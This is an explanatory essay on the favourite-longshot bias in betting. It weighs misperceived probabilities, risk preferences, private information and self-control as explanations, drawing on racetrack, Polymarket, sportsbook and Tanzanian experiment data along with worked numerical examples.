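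Another test compared exactas with quinellas. Snowberg and Wolfers illustrate it with the same pair of horses in the journal version of their paper, *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (2010). If bettors love risk and know the odds, an exacta at 39/1 should win about 1.8 per cent of the time and a quinella at 20/1 about 4.6 per cent. The 4/1 horse should therefore finish ahead in only about 40 per cent of the races where these two horses finish first and second, even though it is the stronger horse.

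The records give payouts only for winning combinations. When the 9/1 horse wins, the recorded exacta is the one at 44/1, and the risk-love explanation then implies that this horse had only about a 35 per cent chance of finishing ahead of the other. So whichever horse wins, the risk-love explanation implies that the other was more likely to win. Across 60,288 races, its predictions were negatively correlated with the results, while those of the misjudgement explanation were positively correlated.

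### What the exactas rule out

The result depends on how bettors combine the two parts of an exacta. A risk-neutral bettor might first work out correctly that the bet has a 1 in 56 chance, and only then misjudge that chance as she would for a single horse. On the exponential curve, a single horse with that chance would have odds of about 38.5/1, so she would accept those odds on the exacta too, just as the risk lover would.

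Exactas therefore distinguish people who judge a bet in two stages from people who judge it as a whole. Snowberg and Wolfers defend the two-stage assumption by citing experiments in which people failed to combine the stages of a gamble. If they are right, their results count against any explanation in which bettors know the odds and value a win at long odds more highly, whether for the money or for the thrill.

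The test suggests that bettors depart from expected value because of how they treat probabilities rather than how they value money. But it doesn't show that they hold false beliefs because, as Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge, π can also stand for the decision weight that a well-informed bettor gives to a probability.

### Comparing one race with another

The two explanations account equally well for the average return on win bets at each level of odds. Snowberg and Wolfers note that comparing whole races could, in principle, distinguish between them without using exactas.

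Suppose that bettors are indifferent among the horses in a race. If they know the chances and have a curved utility function U, then p<sub>A</sub>U(O<sub>A</sub>) = p<sub>B</sub>U(O<sub>B</sub>), where p is a horse's true chance of winning and O is its odds. The ratio of the true chances of a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse must then be the same in every race. If bettors are instead risk-neutral and distort the chances, the ratio of the distorted chances must be the same in every race, but the ratio of the true chances can vary.

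Bruno Jullien and Bernard Salanié took this approach in *The Attitudes Towards Risk of Racetrack Bettors*, a working paper on 34,443 British races. They found that adding probability weights to expected utility did not improve the fit, but that cumulative prospect theory, which weights the chances of gains and losses separately, fitted better. Snowberg and Wolfers count the published version, from 2000, as evidence for misperception, but they also cite a 2007 study by Amit Gandhi that favoured preferences. Both studies had to assume particular shapes for the curves. Charpin later repeated Jullien and Salanié's comparison with French bets from 2013 to 2015 and found that both kinds of probability weighting fitted better than expected utility.

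### Bettors who differ from one another

All these models describe a single typical bettor, although a racetrack crowd probably includes cautious people, risk lovers, experts and novices. *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences* (Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues, 2019) showed how to learn about these differences without data on individual bets.

They imagine lining bettors up from those most drawn to favourites to those most drawn to longshots. If 60 per cent of the money is on the favourite and everyone bets the same amount, the person 60 per cent of the way along the line must be indifferent between the favourite and the next horse. That person's indifference shows how they trade a higher chance of winning against a larger payout. In other races, the indifferent person is at a different point in the line, so those races reveal other bettors' preferences.

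Chiappori and colleagues applied this method to win bets in more than 25,000 American races. The table shows how much better several models scored than a model in which everyone is risk-neutral and knows the odds. The score rises with a closer fit and falls with extra parameters, so higher is better.

| Model | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Weighted probabilities, with straight-line utility | 29.7 |
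| Curved utility, with correct probabilities | 49.9 |
| Curved utility that differs between bettors | 56.7 |
| Curved utility and weighted probabilities | 61.2 |
| A more general mixture of the two | 73.1 |

Curved utility alone did better than weighted probabilities alone, the opposite of what Snowberg and Wolfers found with exactas. The best models used both, and in those models the weights had more effect than the curvature. The exponential curve and other standard utility functions did not fit the data. Allowing bettors to differ helped only a little, but this may be because they differ in more complicated ways than a single line can represent. For more than half of the bettors on the boundaries, the estimated risk preferences did not follow the order that the method assumes.

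The method also assumes that all bettors start from the true chances, even if they weight those chances differently. It therefore doesn't allow for bettors who disagree about which horse is likely to win, and it can't show whether an estimated weight reflects a preference or a shared false belief.

In 2015, Gandhi and Ricardo Serrano-Padial assumed the opposite, that bettors are all risk-neutral but hold different beliefs. According to Chiappori and colleagues, the two estimated that about 70 per cent of bettors had correct beliefs and the rest had less accurate ones. A minority of mistaken bettors can produce the bias by betting too much on longshots.

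For example, suppose a race has two horses, with true chances of winning of 90 and 10 per cent, and the track takes 20 per cent of the money bet. Well-informed bettors stake 70 per cent of the total, and the others split the remaining 30 per cent evenly between the horses. If the informed bettors all back the favourite, it attracts 85 per cent of the money and the longshot 15 per cent. A dollar on the favourite then returns an average of 0.8 × 0.90/0.85, or 85 cents, while a dollar on the longshot returns 0.8 × 0.10/0.15, or 53 cents.

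The informed bettors are right to choose the favourite, but they still lose money, so they must have another reason to bet, such as enjoyment. They can't correct the odds at a profit because the track's take is too large. Most of the money came from people who correctly put the longshot's chance at 10 per cent, but an economist who assumed that all bettors were alike and risk-neutral would conclude that the typical bettor put it at 15 per cent.

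The odds don't reveal the average belief either. They show only that the people who backed the longshot thought its chance was above 15 per cent and the other bettors thought it was below. The odds would be the same whether the longshot's backers put its chance at 20 per cent or 60. Charles Manski made this point about prediction markets, where people trade claims on future events. As *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) summarises it, prices do not identify the average belief when traders differ in their beliefs or risk preferences.

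Bettors may also get their false beliefs from the track. American racetracks hand out race cards with "morning-line" odds, which an official chooses before the race and which don't affect the payouts. Green, Lee and Rothschild (2018), in *The Favorite-Longshot Midas*, compared these odds with the results of 30,631 races at 30 tracks. Morning-line odds of 30/1 imply a chance of about 3 per cent, but horses given those odds won about 1 per cent of the time. Horses at 1/1 won nearly two races in three, rather than the half that their odds imply.

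The favourite-longshot bias was severe at some tracks and absent at others, and tracks with accurate morning lines (the odds printed on the race card) generally had unbiased betting odds. Someone who trusted a race card that overstated longshots' chances would overestimate them too, even if she had no general tendency to misjudge small chances. A taste for risk could explain the differences between tracks only if different tracks attracted people with different tastes for risk.

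Green and colleagues argue that tracks deliberately distort the morning lines to attract well-informed bettors, who then pay the track its share. But track officials say they set the lines to predict how the public will bet. If so, a biased morning line could partly reflect the public's bias instead of causing it.

### Informed bettors and late money

The bias can also appear when nobody loves risk or makes a mistake. In *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) attribute it to pari-mutuel bettors having to choose before they know the final odds.

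Suppose two horses look equally good, and ten people each receive a private tip that is right 60 per cent of the time. Each bets $1 on the horse her tip favours, and no one sees the other bets until betting closes. Seven back horse A and three back horse B. Each tip for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tip for B divides them by 1.5. A has four more tips than B, so the odds in its favour are 1.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 5 to 1, a chance of 83.5 per cent.

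But only 70 per cent of the money is on A. Before the track's take, a dollar on A gains 19 cents on average and a dollar on B loses 45 cents. The favourite is the better bet, but bettors learn about the seven-to-three split too late to use it. The three people who backed B also chose as well as they could, given their tips.

The bias depends on how good the tips are. If each tip were right only 52 per cent of the time, the same seven bets would give A a 58 per cent chance. Bettors would then have put too much money on A, and the longshot would be the better bet.

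*Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of such private information in Japanese races from 2004 to 2023. It uses Japan Racing Association records of the odds at roughly five-minute intervals. Bettors placed nearly half their money in the last five minutes of betting. Well-informed bettors have good reason to wait, because an early bet would reveal what they know.

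Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds fell in the last five minutes gave better returns. According to the version revised in 2026, a 10 per cent fall was associated with an extra return of about 3.4 yen on a 100-yen bet. At the median odds, this extra return was 14 times the difference in returns between horses whose final odds differed by 10 per cent. The link between odds changes and returns was strongest close to the start of the race, as one would expect if informed bettors wait until then to bet.

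A fixed taste for risk and a fixed error about small chances both imply that horses with the same final odds should give the same returns, so neither predicts this finding. But late information may not account for the whole bias. When Hanyu and colleagues allowed for late changes in the odds, the relation between final odds and returns weakened by a little under a third. The rest could reflect preferences, mistakes, or private information that late changes don't capture.

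Other tests gave mixed support. The bias was weaker on tracks in poor condition, where private tips are probably less reliable. But it was also weaker in races with an unusually large share of late bets, where more informed money should have made it stronger. Hanyu and colleagues suggest that those races may attract more people with weak information, but they couldn't observe who was betting.

They also tested whether private information could mislead economists who estimate preferences. They simulated nine-horse races in which risk-neutral bettors acted on private information, then applied the method of Chiappori and colleagues to the results. In the best-fitting model, all bettors had the same curved utility and weighted the probabilities, although the simulated bettors had linear utility and didn't weight probabilities. A model of this kind was also among the best for the real American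 races. So a good fit doesn't show that bettors weight probabilities, let alone that they misjudge them.

Snowberg and Wolfers list Ottaviani and Sørensen's private-information theory among those with implications similar to misperception, so misperception's success in explaining the exacta results does not rule out private information.

### Longshots on Polymarket

In a prediction market, unlike a pari-mutuel pool, traders know the price when they buy. On Polymarket, a large online prediction market, a token pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, and people can trade it until the outcome is known. Someone who pays 8 cents for a token on a candidate gains 92 cents if the candidate wins.

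Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They defined longshots as tokens bought for less than 10 cents and favourites as tokens bought for 90 cents or more, and calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved.

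The average return on longshots depended on how the trades were grouped. Polymarket often lists several questions under one event, such as a separate question for each candidate in an election.

| What counts equally | Average return on longshots | Average return on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Each question | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.4% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.8% |

Longshots can show an average loss across questions but an average gain across events. Suppose they lose 10 per cent on each of nine questions about one event and gain 20 per cent on the only question about another. The average over the ten questions is a loss of 7 per cent, but the average over the two events is a gain of 5 per cent. On Polymarket, longshots likewise tended to have worse returns in events with many questions. Returns were also worse in the events that attracted the most spending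 on longshots, which explains the large loss per dollar. That loss is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 47 per cent to a gain of 8 per cent.

An economist who inferred a single attitude to risk from these averages could therefore find either a taste for longshots or an aversion to them in the same trades. The pattern also varied by subject, with longshots clearly losing money and favourites clearly gaining in politics and cryptocurrency, but not in sports. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe argue that a general tendency to misjudge chances should have appeared in sports too.

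The size of the errors also fits poorly with the usual account of misperception, in which people misjudge very small and very large chances most. Buyers of longshots paid an average of 1.17 cents per token, so the 19 per cent loss came from an average error of only 0.23 percentage points. The largest errors were in the middle of the price range, where tokens that cost between 35 and 40 cents paid off nearly 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

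Some of the loss may be the cost of buying quickly. When each question counted equally, buyers who accepted a seller's price for a longshot lost 31.2 per cent, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5 per cent. Per dollar spent, the losses were much closer, at 22.2 and 17.6 per cent. An observer who ignored this cost could mistake impatience for a love of risk or an exaggerated belief in the longshot's chances.

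*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* points out that the balance between private information and noise shifts as public information arrives, so the favorite-longshot bias can change as the outcome approaches. A single estimate for all trades would not show such changes.

### What individual accounts add

Unlike racetrack odds, Polymarket's records show whether the same accounts keep buying longshots. Each month, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the tenth of accounts that had spent unusually large shares of their money on longshots over the previous six months, given their other trading habits. These accounts accounted for 26.6 per cent of the dollars spent on longshots the next month. Six months later, 30.4 per cent of those that could still be classified were in the top tenth again, compared with the 10 per cent expected if past habits made no difference.

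The habitual buyers lost 22.0 per cent on their longshots, and other accounts lost 20.3 per cent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take this as evidence against a distinct group of risk lovers bearing most of the losses. The similar returns do show that the losses are widespread, but they are weak evidence about motives, because two people who buy the same token at the same price get the same return even if one loves risk and the other is wrong about the chances.

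A lasting habit does not reveal its cause either. Someone may bet on longshots every month because she likes large prizes or because she always overestimates small chances. Accounts also do not correspond exactly to people, since one person can have several.

Experience might help separate these explanations if traders learn from their mistakes. The two least experienced fifths of accounts lost 38 and 44 per cent on longshots, while the other three lost between 22 and 24 per cent. But much of this difference may come from what each group chose to trade. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared purchases on the same question, in the same week and at nearly the same price, the most experienced traders did only 0.83 percentage points better than average.

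Experienced traders who still lose money on longshots may enjoy them, or they may never have learned the true chances. If a token costs 1 cent and has a 0.8 per cent chance of paying $1, buyers lose a fifth of their money on average. But the token loses 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a fairly priced one. Even someone who has bought hundreds of such tokens would find it hard to tell the difference from her own results.

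## What happens when bettors are asked what they expect, or corrected?

A bet alone doesn't show what the bettor believes or what she likes, but asking her can reveal what she believes. In the imaginary shop described earlier, customers pay $1 for a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of returning $60. If they say the chance is 1 in 60, their mistaken belief is enough to explain why they buy. If they correctly say 1 in 100, they must like risk or enjoy playing. If they say 1 in 80, the ticket would be worth 75 cents to a risk-neutral customer, so a liking for risk or for the game must make up the other 25 cents.

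Researchers can also correct a mistaken belief and see whether betting changes. If the belief was driving someone's betting, she should bet less once she no longer holds it. Both approaches work only if people reveal what they believe.

### How reported beliefs can mislead

A bettor who gets nothing for an accurate answer may report what she hopes will happen, or claim more confidence than she has in order to look like an expert. Researchers therefore often pay for accuracy, but then her answer can depend on her attitude to risk.

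Suppose she reports a probability q that a team will win. A common scheme, the quadratic scoring rule, pays her

8 × [1 − (1 − q)²] dollars if the team wins, and 8 × [1 − q²] dollars if it doesn't.

A risk-neutral person earns the most on average by reporting her true belief. But a risk-loving person who thinks a team has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and whose utility is the square of the payment, does best by reporting 80 per cent. A risk-averse person with the same belief, whose utility is the square root of the payment, does best by reporting about 58 per cent. A love of risk can therefore look like overconfidence, even in a survey meant to distinguish the two.

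The binarized scoring rule uses the same formulas to set her chance of winning a fixed $8 prize. Like the earlier bets that pay in chances of winning, it removes the effect of her attitude to risk. But as *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out, it also shares their assumption that the prize is worth the same to her whichever event occurs, which may not be true for a fan.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on students in Pittsburgh. The researchers told the students the true chance that a randomly chosen urn was red rather than blue, then asked them to report that chance, so any other answer was false. The table shows what a student could win when the true chance of red was 80 per cent.

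| Reported chance of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (true) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70 per cent lowers the student's overall chances by only one percentage point, and it greatly improves her chances if the urn is blue. Students who saw detailed information about the rewards often gave false answers, which tended to be too close to 50 per cent. Students who didn't see this information gave far fewer false answers, and those didn't lean towards 50 per cent. Another group was at first about as honest as the students without the information, but gave more false answers as they learned from feedback how the rewards worked.

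*Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported that over 40 per cent of answers were wrong when students had full information. Only 15 per cent of students consistently told the truth. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed that answers lean towards the centre. The problem may be widespread, since *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed experiments and concluded that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest answers.

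Such a lean could mislead someone studying gamblers. A racetrack bettor might correctly believe that a longshot has a 5 per cent chance and a favourite an 80 per cent chance, but report 15 and 70 per cent. She would seem to overestimate longshots and underestimate favourites, which is the mistake that could explain the favourite-longshot bias. If she were instead overconfident about a favourite, she would seem less so than she was.

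### What 444 sports bettors expected

Brown and colleagues compared bettors' forecasts with their results. In spring 2024 they advertised on social media for Americans who bet on sports at least once a week and had wagered at least $100 in the past 30 days. Of the 6,155 people who qualified, 2,062 agreed to take part and 555 linked all their accounts at six large sportsbooks to the study. The main analysis covers 444 of them, whose accounts showed nearly every bet they had placed since the start of the year.

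The participants bet frequently, wagering a median of $153 a week, and 81 per cent said betting made watching sports more fun. Of the participants, 96 per cent were men. They were unusually well off and well educated, with an average household income of $156,000, and 82 per cent had a bachelor's degree. They knew more about gambling than weekly sports bettors in a national survey, so typical bettors may be more mistaken than these participants.

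In three surveys over two months, participants were asked how much they expected to gain or lose for every $100 they wagered over the next 30 days. On average they expected to break even, but they lost $7.50 per $100 wagered.

Brown and colleagues considered two explanations for the forecasts other than mistaken beliefs. If participants had misunderstood the question, they should have overstated their past returns too, but they remembered doing slightly worse than they had. If they had exaggerated to protect their pride, a reward for accuracy should have made their forecasts more modest, but offering one to a random group made no difference.

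Participants seem to have remembered their losses but expected to do better in future. Brown and colleagues suggest that they may have attributed their losses to bad luck and their wins to skill.

Individual errors are harder to measure than the average error because luck can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose someone places 75 equal bets in a month, each returning $4.60 per dollar if it wins. These are roughly the median figures for the participants. If she loses 7.5 cents per dollar in the long run, luck alone will put her monthly result more than 21 cents per dollar above or below that figure in about one month in three.

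To reduce this noise, Brown and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in forecast errors came from luck and from inconsistent answers. They then moved each person's measured error towards the average. If half the variation was noise, for instance, and the average error was 8 cents, someone with a measured error of 20 cents would get an estimated error of 14 cents. After this correction, 10 per cent of participants overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar, and 9 per cent underestimated them.

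### Why parlays produce larger errors

Participants who wagered much of their money on parlays, bets that pay only if several outcomes all occur, overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than participants who bet little on parlays. Their forecasts were similar to other people's, but their results were much worse.

Small errors in estimating the chance of each outcome can produce this pattern because they compound, as in the custom football bet described earlier. Suppose a bettor risks $1.10 to win $1 on an event with a 50 per cent chance. She loses 4.5 cents per dollar on average, but expects to break even if she thinks the chance is 52.4 per cent. If she combines four independent bets like this into a parlay and the sportsbook multiplies the payouts, she loses 17 cents per dollar on average, but still expects to break even if she holds the same belief about each event.

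Brown and colleagues found that parlays were strongly linked to overoptimism even after accounting for the odds, which had no separate effect. This suggests that the larger errors on parlays don't arise just because parlays usually have long odds and bettors overestimate small chances. The result fits the racetrack evidence from exactas, where a model in which bettors judged each part of the bet separately predicted the odds better than a model in which they loved risk.

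The comparison doesn't show that parlays cause overoptimism, because overoptimistic people may choose them more often. It still matters for the industry as a whole, because in a handful of states parlays bring in 60 to 75 per cent of sportsbooks' revenue from 25 to 35 per cent of the money wagered, according to Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026).

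### Betting more than one planned

Poor self-control can also lead people to bet more than they want to on reflection, even if they forecast their losses correctly. Brown and colleagues measured this problem separately by offering participants a reward for betting less.

The "Bet Less Bonus" paid participants $6 for every $10 they cut from their average daily betting over the next 30 days. A $10 daily cut adds up to $300, so the bonus paid 2 cents for each dollar not wagered. Participants chose between the bonus and various fixed payments, which showed how much they valued the bonus.

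The bonus is equivalent to a lump sum from which the bettor pays back 2 cents for every dollar she wagers. Based on participants' own predictions, the lump sum averaged $27.75, and the higher cost of betting reduced its value by $12.03 through repayments and lost enjoyment. Someone who expected to be happy with her future betting should therefore have valued the bonus at $15.72.

Participants valued the bonus at $17.58 on average, or $1.86 more. They expected it to make them bet $274 less, so they were willing to pay about 0.7 cents per dollar of reduced betting. Stanford IFDM compares the bonus to a swear jar, which someone might set up to help herself swear less.

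This method measures only the temptation people foresee. Someone who underestimates her future temptation should bet more than she predicted, but on average, participants bet slightly less than they predicted. Brown and colleagues therefore used 0.7 cents as their estimate of the whole self-control problem. The study was too small to examine severe gambling addiction, where the problem could be much larger.

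Brown and colleagues also asked a random half of participants to choose weekly limits in their sportsbook apps. They could choose a limit so high that it would never restrict them. Some people with signs of a self-control problem set limits low enough to restrict their betting, and almost nobody else did. This suggests the measure of self-control problems picked up a real wish to bet less. But the limits would have cut betting by only 3 per cent on average, perhaps because people were unsure how much they would want to bet later.

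### How much betting is left for enjoyment?

The model in the study allows people to bet because they enjoy it. In slightly simplified notation, a bettor chooses the amount x that maximises

y + (r + b + s)x + z(x).

Here y is her other income, r is her true average return per dollar, b is her overoptimism, and s is her temptation. The function z(x) is her enjoyment from betting, which grows more slowly as she bets more. To measure what is good for her, Brown and colleagues remove b and s but keep z.

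Suppose temptation plays no part and her true loss is 7.5 cents per dollar bet. If she knows this, she stops when the next dollar would bring less than 7.5 cents' worth of enjoyment. If she expects to break even, she keeps betting until the next dollar would bring no enjoyment. Her mistake makes her bet too much, even though part of her betting reflects a real taste for gambling.

Brown and colleagues estimated how much the mistake affects betting by asking participants how they would respond to worse odds. The answers implied that people would bet about 11 per cent less for each extra cent of cost per dollar. At that rate, someone who overestimates her returns by the average of 7.8 cents per dollar would bet 58 per cent less if she knew her true returns. Removing the average temptation as well would bring the reduction to 61 per cent.

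The model attributes that 39 per cent to preference, but the researchers didn't measure preference directly, so the figure would also include any bias they didn't measure. For example, a bettor may underestimate how bad losing will feel, as the England supporters described earlier seem to have done. The model also assumes that the value of money rises in proportion to the amount, so it can't separate enjoyment of gambling from a love of risk.

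Some other evidence suggests that participants valued betting. Brown and colleagues asked them how much they would have to be paid to stop betting on the linked apps for 30 days. On average, their answers implied that betting was worth more to them than their overoptimism cost them.

The division between mistakes and preferences also determines the best tax in the model. Each person's ideal tax would equal what she ignores when she bets, which is the sum of her overoptimism and her temptation. A government can't set a separate tax for each bettor, so Brown and colleagues calculated the best single rate. It is an average of bettors' biases, with more weight on people who would reduce their betting by more dollars in response to it.

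For example, suppose one person wagers $100 a week and overestimates her returns by 12 cents per dollar, while another wagers $900 and overestimates by 4 cents. The simple average is 8 cents. If a tax reduces both people's betting by the same percentage, the average weighted by the size of each person's reduction is 4.8 cents. Heavy bettors in the study were also less overoptimistic, so the best tax rate was 4.97 cents per dollar, below the simple average of 8.5 cents for the two biases combined. Existing taxes averaged about 2 cents.

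A tax of 4.97 cents would reduce betting by about 30 per cent. Brown and colleagues had put the best rate at 5.17 cents in a January 2025 version, but the estimate depends much more on how one interprets the forecasts. If the 7.8 cents reflected a harmless preference instead of a mistake, only the self-control problem would justify a tax, and the best rate would be about 0.7 cents, less than bettors already pay.

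Even the best single tax rate would charge some people for mistakes they don't make. In the model, it achieves only about half the benefit of taxes matched to each person's biases. Correcting the mistaken beliefs directly therefore looks attractive.

### Confidence in football

Returns from real sportsbook accounts can't show whether a bettor is overoptimistic about sport in particular or about all gambling. Chegere, Falco and colleagues (2022) compared the two in the Tanzanian experiment described earlier, which they report in *It's a Sure Win!*. They recruited 729 customers of betting shops in Dar es Salaam and gave each one 10,000 shillings, about $4.30, to bet on either a Premier League match or a draw of coloured balls from an urn. Both had three possible outcomes with the same odds.

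Some participants chose which outcome to bet on, and the researchers chose for the others. Each participant then estimated the chance of every outcome and stated the lowest price at which they would sell their ticket. Among those who chose, owners of football tickets put their chance of winning about 16 percentage points higher than owners of urn tickets did, and asked for about 1,700 shillings more. But they lost slightly more money on average, so they weren't better at picking winners.

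The size of the difference in beliefs depended on the question. The 16-point figure comes from asking about all three outcomes and rescaling the answers so that they add up to 100 per cent. When the researchers simply asked people how likely they were to win, the difference was about 7 points.

This affects how much of the higher asking price could be due to enjoyment. Suppose a winning ticket pays 20,000 shillings. For a risk-neutral owner, a 16-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning is worth 3,200 shillings, more than enough to explain the higher price. A 7-point increase is worth 1,400 shillings, which leaves about 300 unexplained. The researchers didn't pay participants for accurate beliefs, so some answers may also have reflected enthusiasm for football.

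The experiment doesn't establish why football made people more optimistic. People were about as overoptimistic when the researchers chose the bet, which seems to count against overconfidence in their own picks. But the researchers usually bet on the stronger team, which most participants would have chosen anyway. On days when more people disagreed with the researchers' choice, those who chose for themselves asked for relatively more money, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The published version by Chegere and colleagues refers more cautiously to "systematic misperceptions" of the risks and returns.

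Fans may also believe what they want to be true, which psychologists call motivated belief. According to SIEPR, the Premier League fans whom Donkor and colleagues studied were too optimistic about their own team even when they saw professional oddsmakers' forecasts. Fans who only lacked information should have moved their predictions closer to the forecasts, although some may have thought they knew more than the oddsmakers.

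The fans' dislike of betting against their team also grew when the team was playing badly. Its supporters then valued winnings from its defeat as much as 47 per cent less than other winnings, compared with 17 to 27 per cent overall. Donkor and colleagues suggest that fans respond to a threat to their identity by becoming more committed. A supporter might therefore bet more loyally after a run of defeats without becoming more confident. Someone who looked only at her bets could wrongly conclude that she believed the team was due for a win.

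### Correcting a belief to test its effect

Even an accurate measure of belief doesn't show that the belief causes someone to bet, because a person who bets for fun may also think she will win. If researchers correct the beliefs of a randomly chosen group and change nothing else, a fall in that group's betting is evidence that their mistaken beliefs were one of the causes.

Brown and colleagues tried correcting bettors' beliefs with a tool that some sportsbooks already offer. They told a random half of participants their actual winnings or losses per $100 since the start of the year, and compared this figure with what the participants had remembered. Participants could then revise their forecasts for the next month.

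Learning their actual past returns changed participants' forecasts only slightly. For each cent by which someone's past returns were better than she remembered, her forecast rose by 0.09 cents. On average, participants hadn't overestimated their past returns, so their forecasts didn't fall. The most overoptimistic bettors didn't lower their forecasts more than others did.

The treatment therefore didn't create the change in belief that the test requires, so if the treated group bet as much as before, that would not show that overoptimism had no effect on betting. Uneven dropout could also distort the comparison. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2024) report in the experiment's public registration, *An Experimental Investigation of Mobile Sports Betting Consumption*, that dropping out was correlated with treatment.

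Participants' predictions suggest that successfully correcting their beliefs could have reduced their betting. Brown and colleagues asked participants how much less they would bet if they learned that their returns were 2 cents per dollar worse than they had thought. They predicted a drop about half as large as the 34 per cent fall that the Bet Less Bonus produced. But the correction was hypothetical, and people may not know how they would react to a real one.

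Chegere and colleagues tried to correct beliefs by showing half of the participants who held football bets the probabilities that the odds implied. This changed neither their stated chances of winning nor their selling prices. The participants may have understood the odds but thought they knew better than the bookmaker.

Lottery players have less reason to think so, because no skill is involved. Chegere and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Juliane Zenker and two co-authors told households in rural Thailand their chances of winning a government lottery. The information didn't reduce what the households were willing to pay for tickets.

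Robert Williams and Dennis Connolly's statistics course, described earlier, didn't make students gamble less either. But such a course can leave other mistaken beliefs in place, because a student can calculate the odds of roulette and still think she is lucky. A sports bettor also can't learn from the mathematics how good she is at picking winners.

Abel, Cole and Zia (2015) used dice to make a lottery's odds easier to grasp. Small probabilities are hard to picture, but most people know how rarely two dice both land on six. The chance is 1 in 36, and it falls to about 1 in 10 million that nine dice all land on six. What people learn this way depends on their rolls, however. About one in eight people who roll a pair of dice five times will get a double six, and they may conclude that long odds are easier to beat than they had thought.

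### When a correction changes nothing

If someone bets as much after a correction as before, the correction may not have changed her belief, or she may have accepted it and have another reason to bet. Measuring her belief again helps separate these explanations.

| Why her betting doesn't change | Her belief after the correction | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't accept the correction | Still mistaken | A more convincing correction reduces her betting |
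| She bets out of habit | Accurate | Her betting falls after something interrupts her routine |
| She gives in to temptation | Accurate | She wants to bet less and may pay for help |
| She likes risk or enjoys betting | Accurate | She is content with how much she bets |

Brown and colleagues' display of past returns and the explanation of odds in Tanzania both fit the first row. The statistics students improved their knowledge, so the other rows are more plausible for them, unless they didn't apply that knowledge outside class. A researcher who didn't measure beliefs again could mistake any of these cases for a real preference.

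The length of the experiment matters too, because a person who has bet every Saturday for years may keep betting out of habit for a while after she stops expecting to win. A short experiment would miss the effect of the correction and make her habit look like a taste for gambling.

The average can also hide opposite changes. Accurate information should discourage people who overestimate their returns, but it may encourage those who underestimate them, as 9 per cent of the American bettors did. If the two effects cancel out, total betting stays the same even though beliefs influence everyone's choices.

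The effect of a small change in belief may also be hard to detect. Suppose a bettor learns that her past returns were 10 cents per dollar worse than she remembered. By Brown and colleagues' estimates, she would lower her forecast by only 0.9 cents and so bet about 9 per cent less. Ordinary changes in the sports calendar could easily cause a larger drop.

A fall in betting after a correction can also be ambiguous. Participants may bet less because they think the researchers want them to. Brown and colleagues found signs of a similar effect with the Bet Less Bonus, whose name made its purpose obvious. Learning the true odds may also make betting less enjoyable, although Brown and colleagues ruled out a large effect of beliefs on how much people enjoy an extra bet.

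Experience can correct bettors more gradually. *Gamblers Learn from Experience* (Blumenstock and Olckers, 2021) found that people in Kenya who bet by mobile phone bet less after poor results and more after good ones, as they would if they were learning how good they were at betting. But the house-money effect and a shortage of cash after losses could produce the same pattern, so changes in betting alone can't show that the gamblers' beliefs became more accurate.

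## If lottery players know the odds, is overweighting them a mistake?

A lottery player may read the odds on her ticket, accept them, and still buy as though her chance of winning were higher. This probability weighting can change her bets in the same way as a mistaken belief, but telling her the odds won't stop it, because she already knows them.

### The weight on a small chance

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight that a person gives to a true chance p:

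w(p) = p<sup>δ</sup> / (p<sup>δ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>δ</sup>)<sup>1/δ</sup>.

If δ is 1, the weight equals the chance, and the two differ more as δ falls. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.61 for choices between possible gains. For a 1 per cent chance, p<sup>δ</sup> is 0.0603 and (1 − p)<sup>δ</sup> is 0.9939. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.61, is 1.090, so the weight is 0.0603/1.090, or 5.5 per cent.

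| True chance | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 42.1% |
| 90% | 71.2% |
| 99% | 91.2% |

Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, sets the probability-weighting parameter at 0.65 for both gains and losses, which gives a 1 per cent chance a weight of 4.7 per cent. He notes that people typically prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. Overweighting small probabilities can explain both choices, and therefore why the same person buys lottery tickets and insurance, without the changes of curvature in Friedman and Savage's utility curve.

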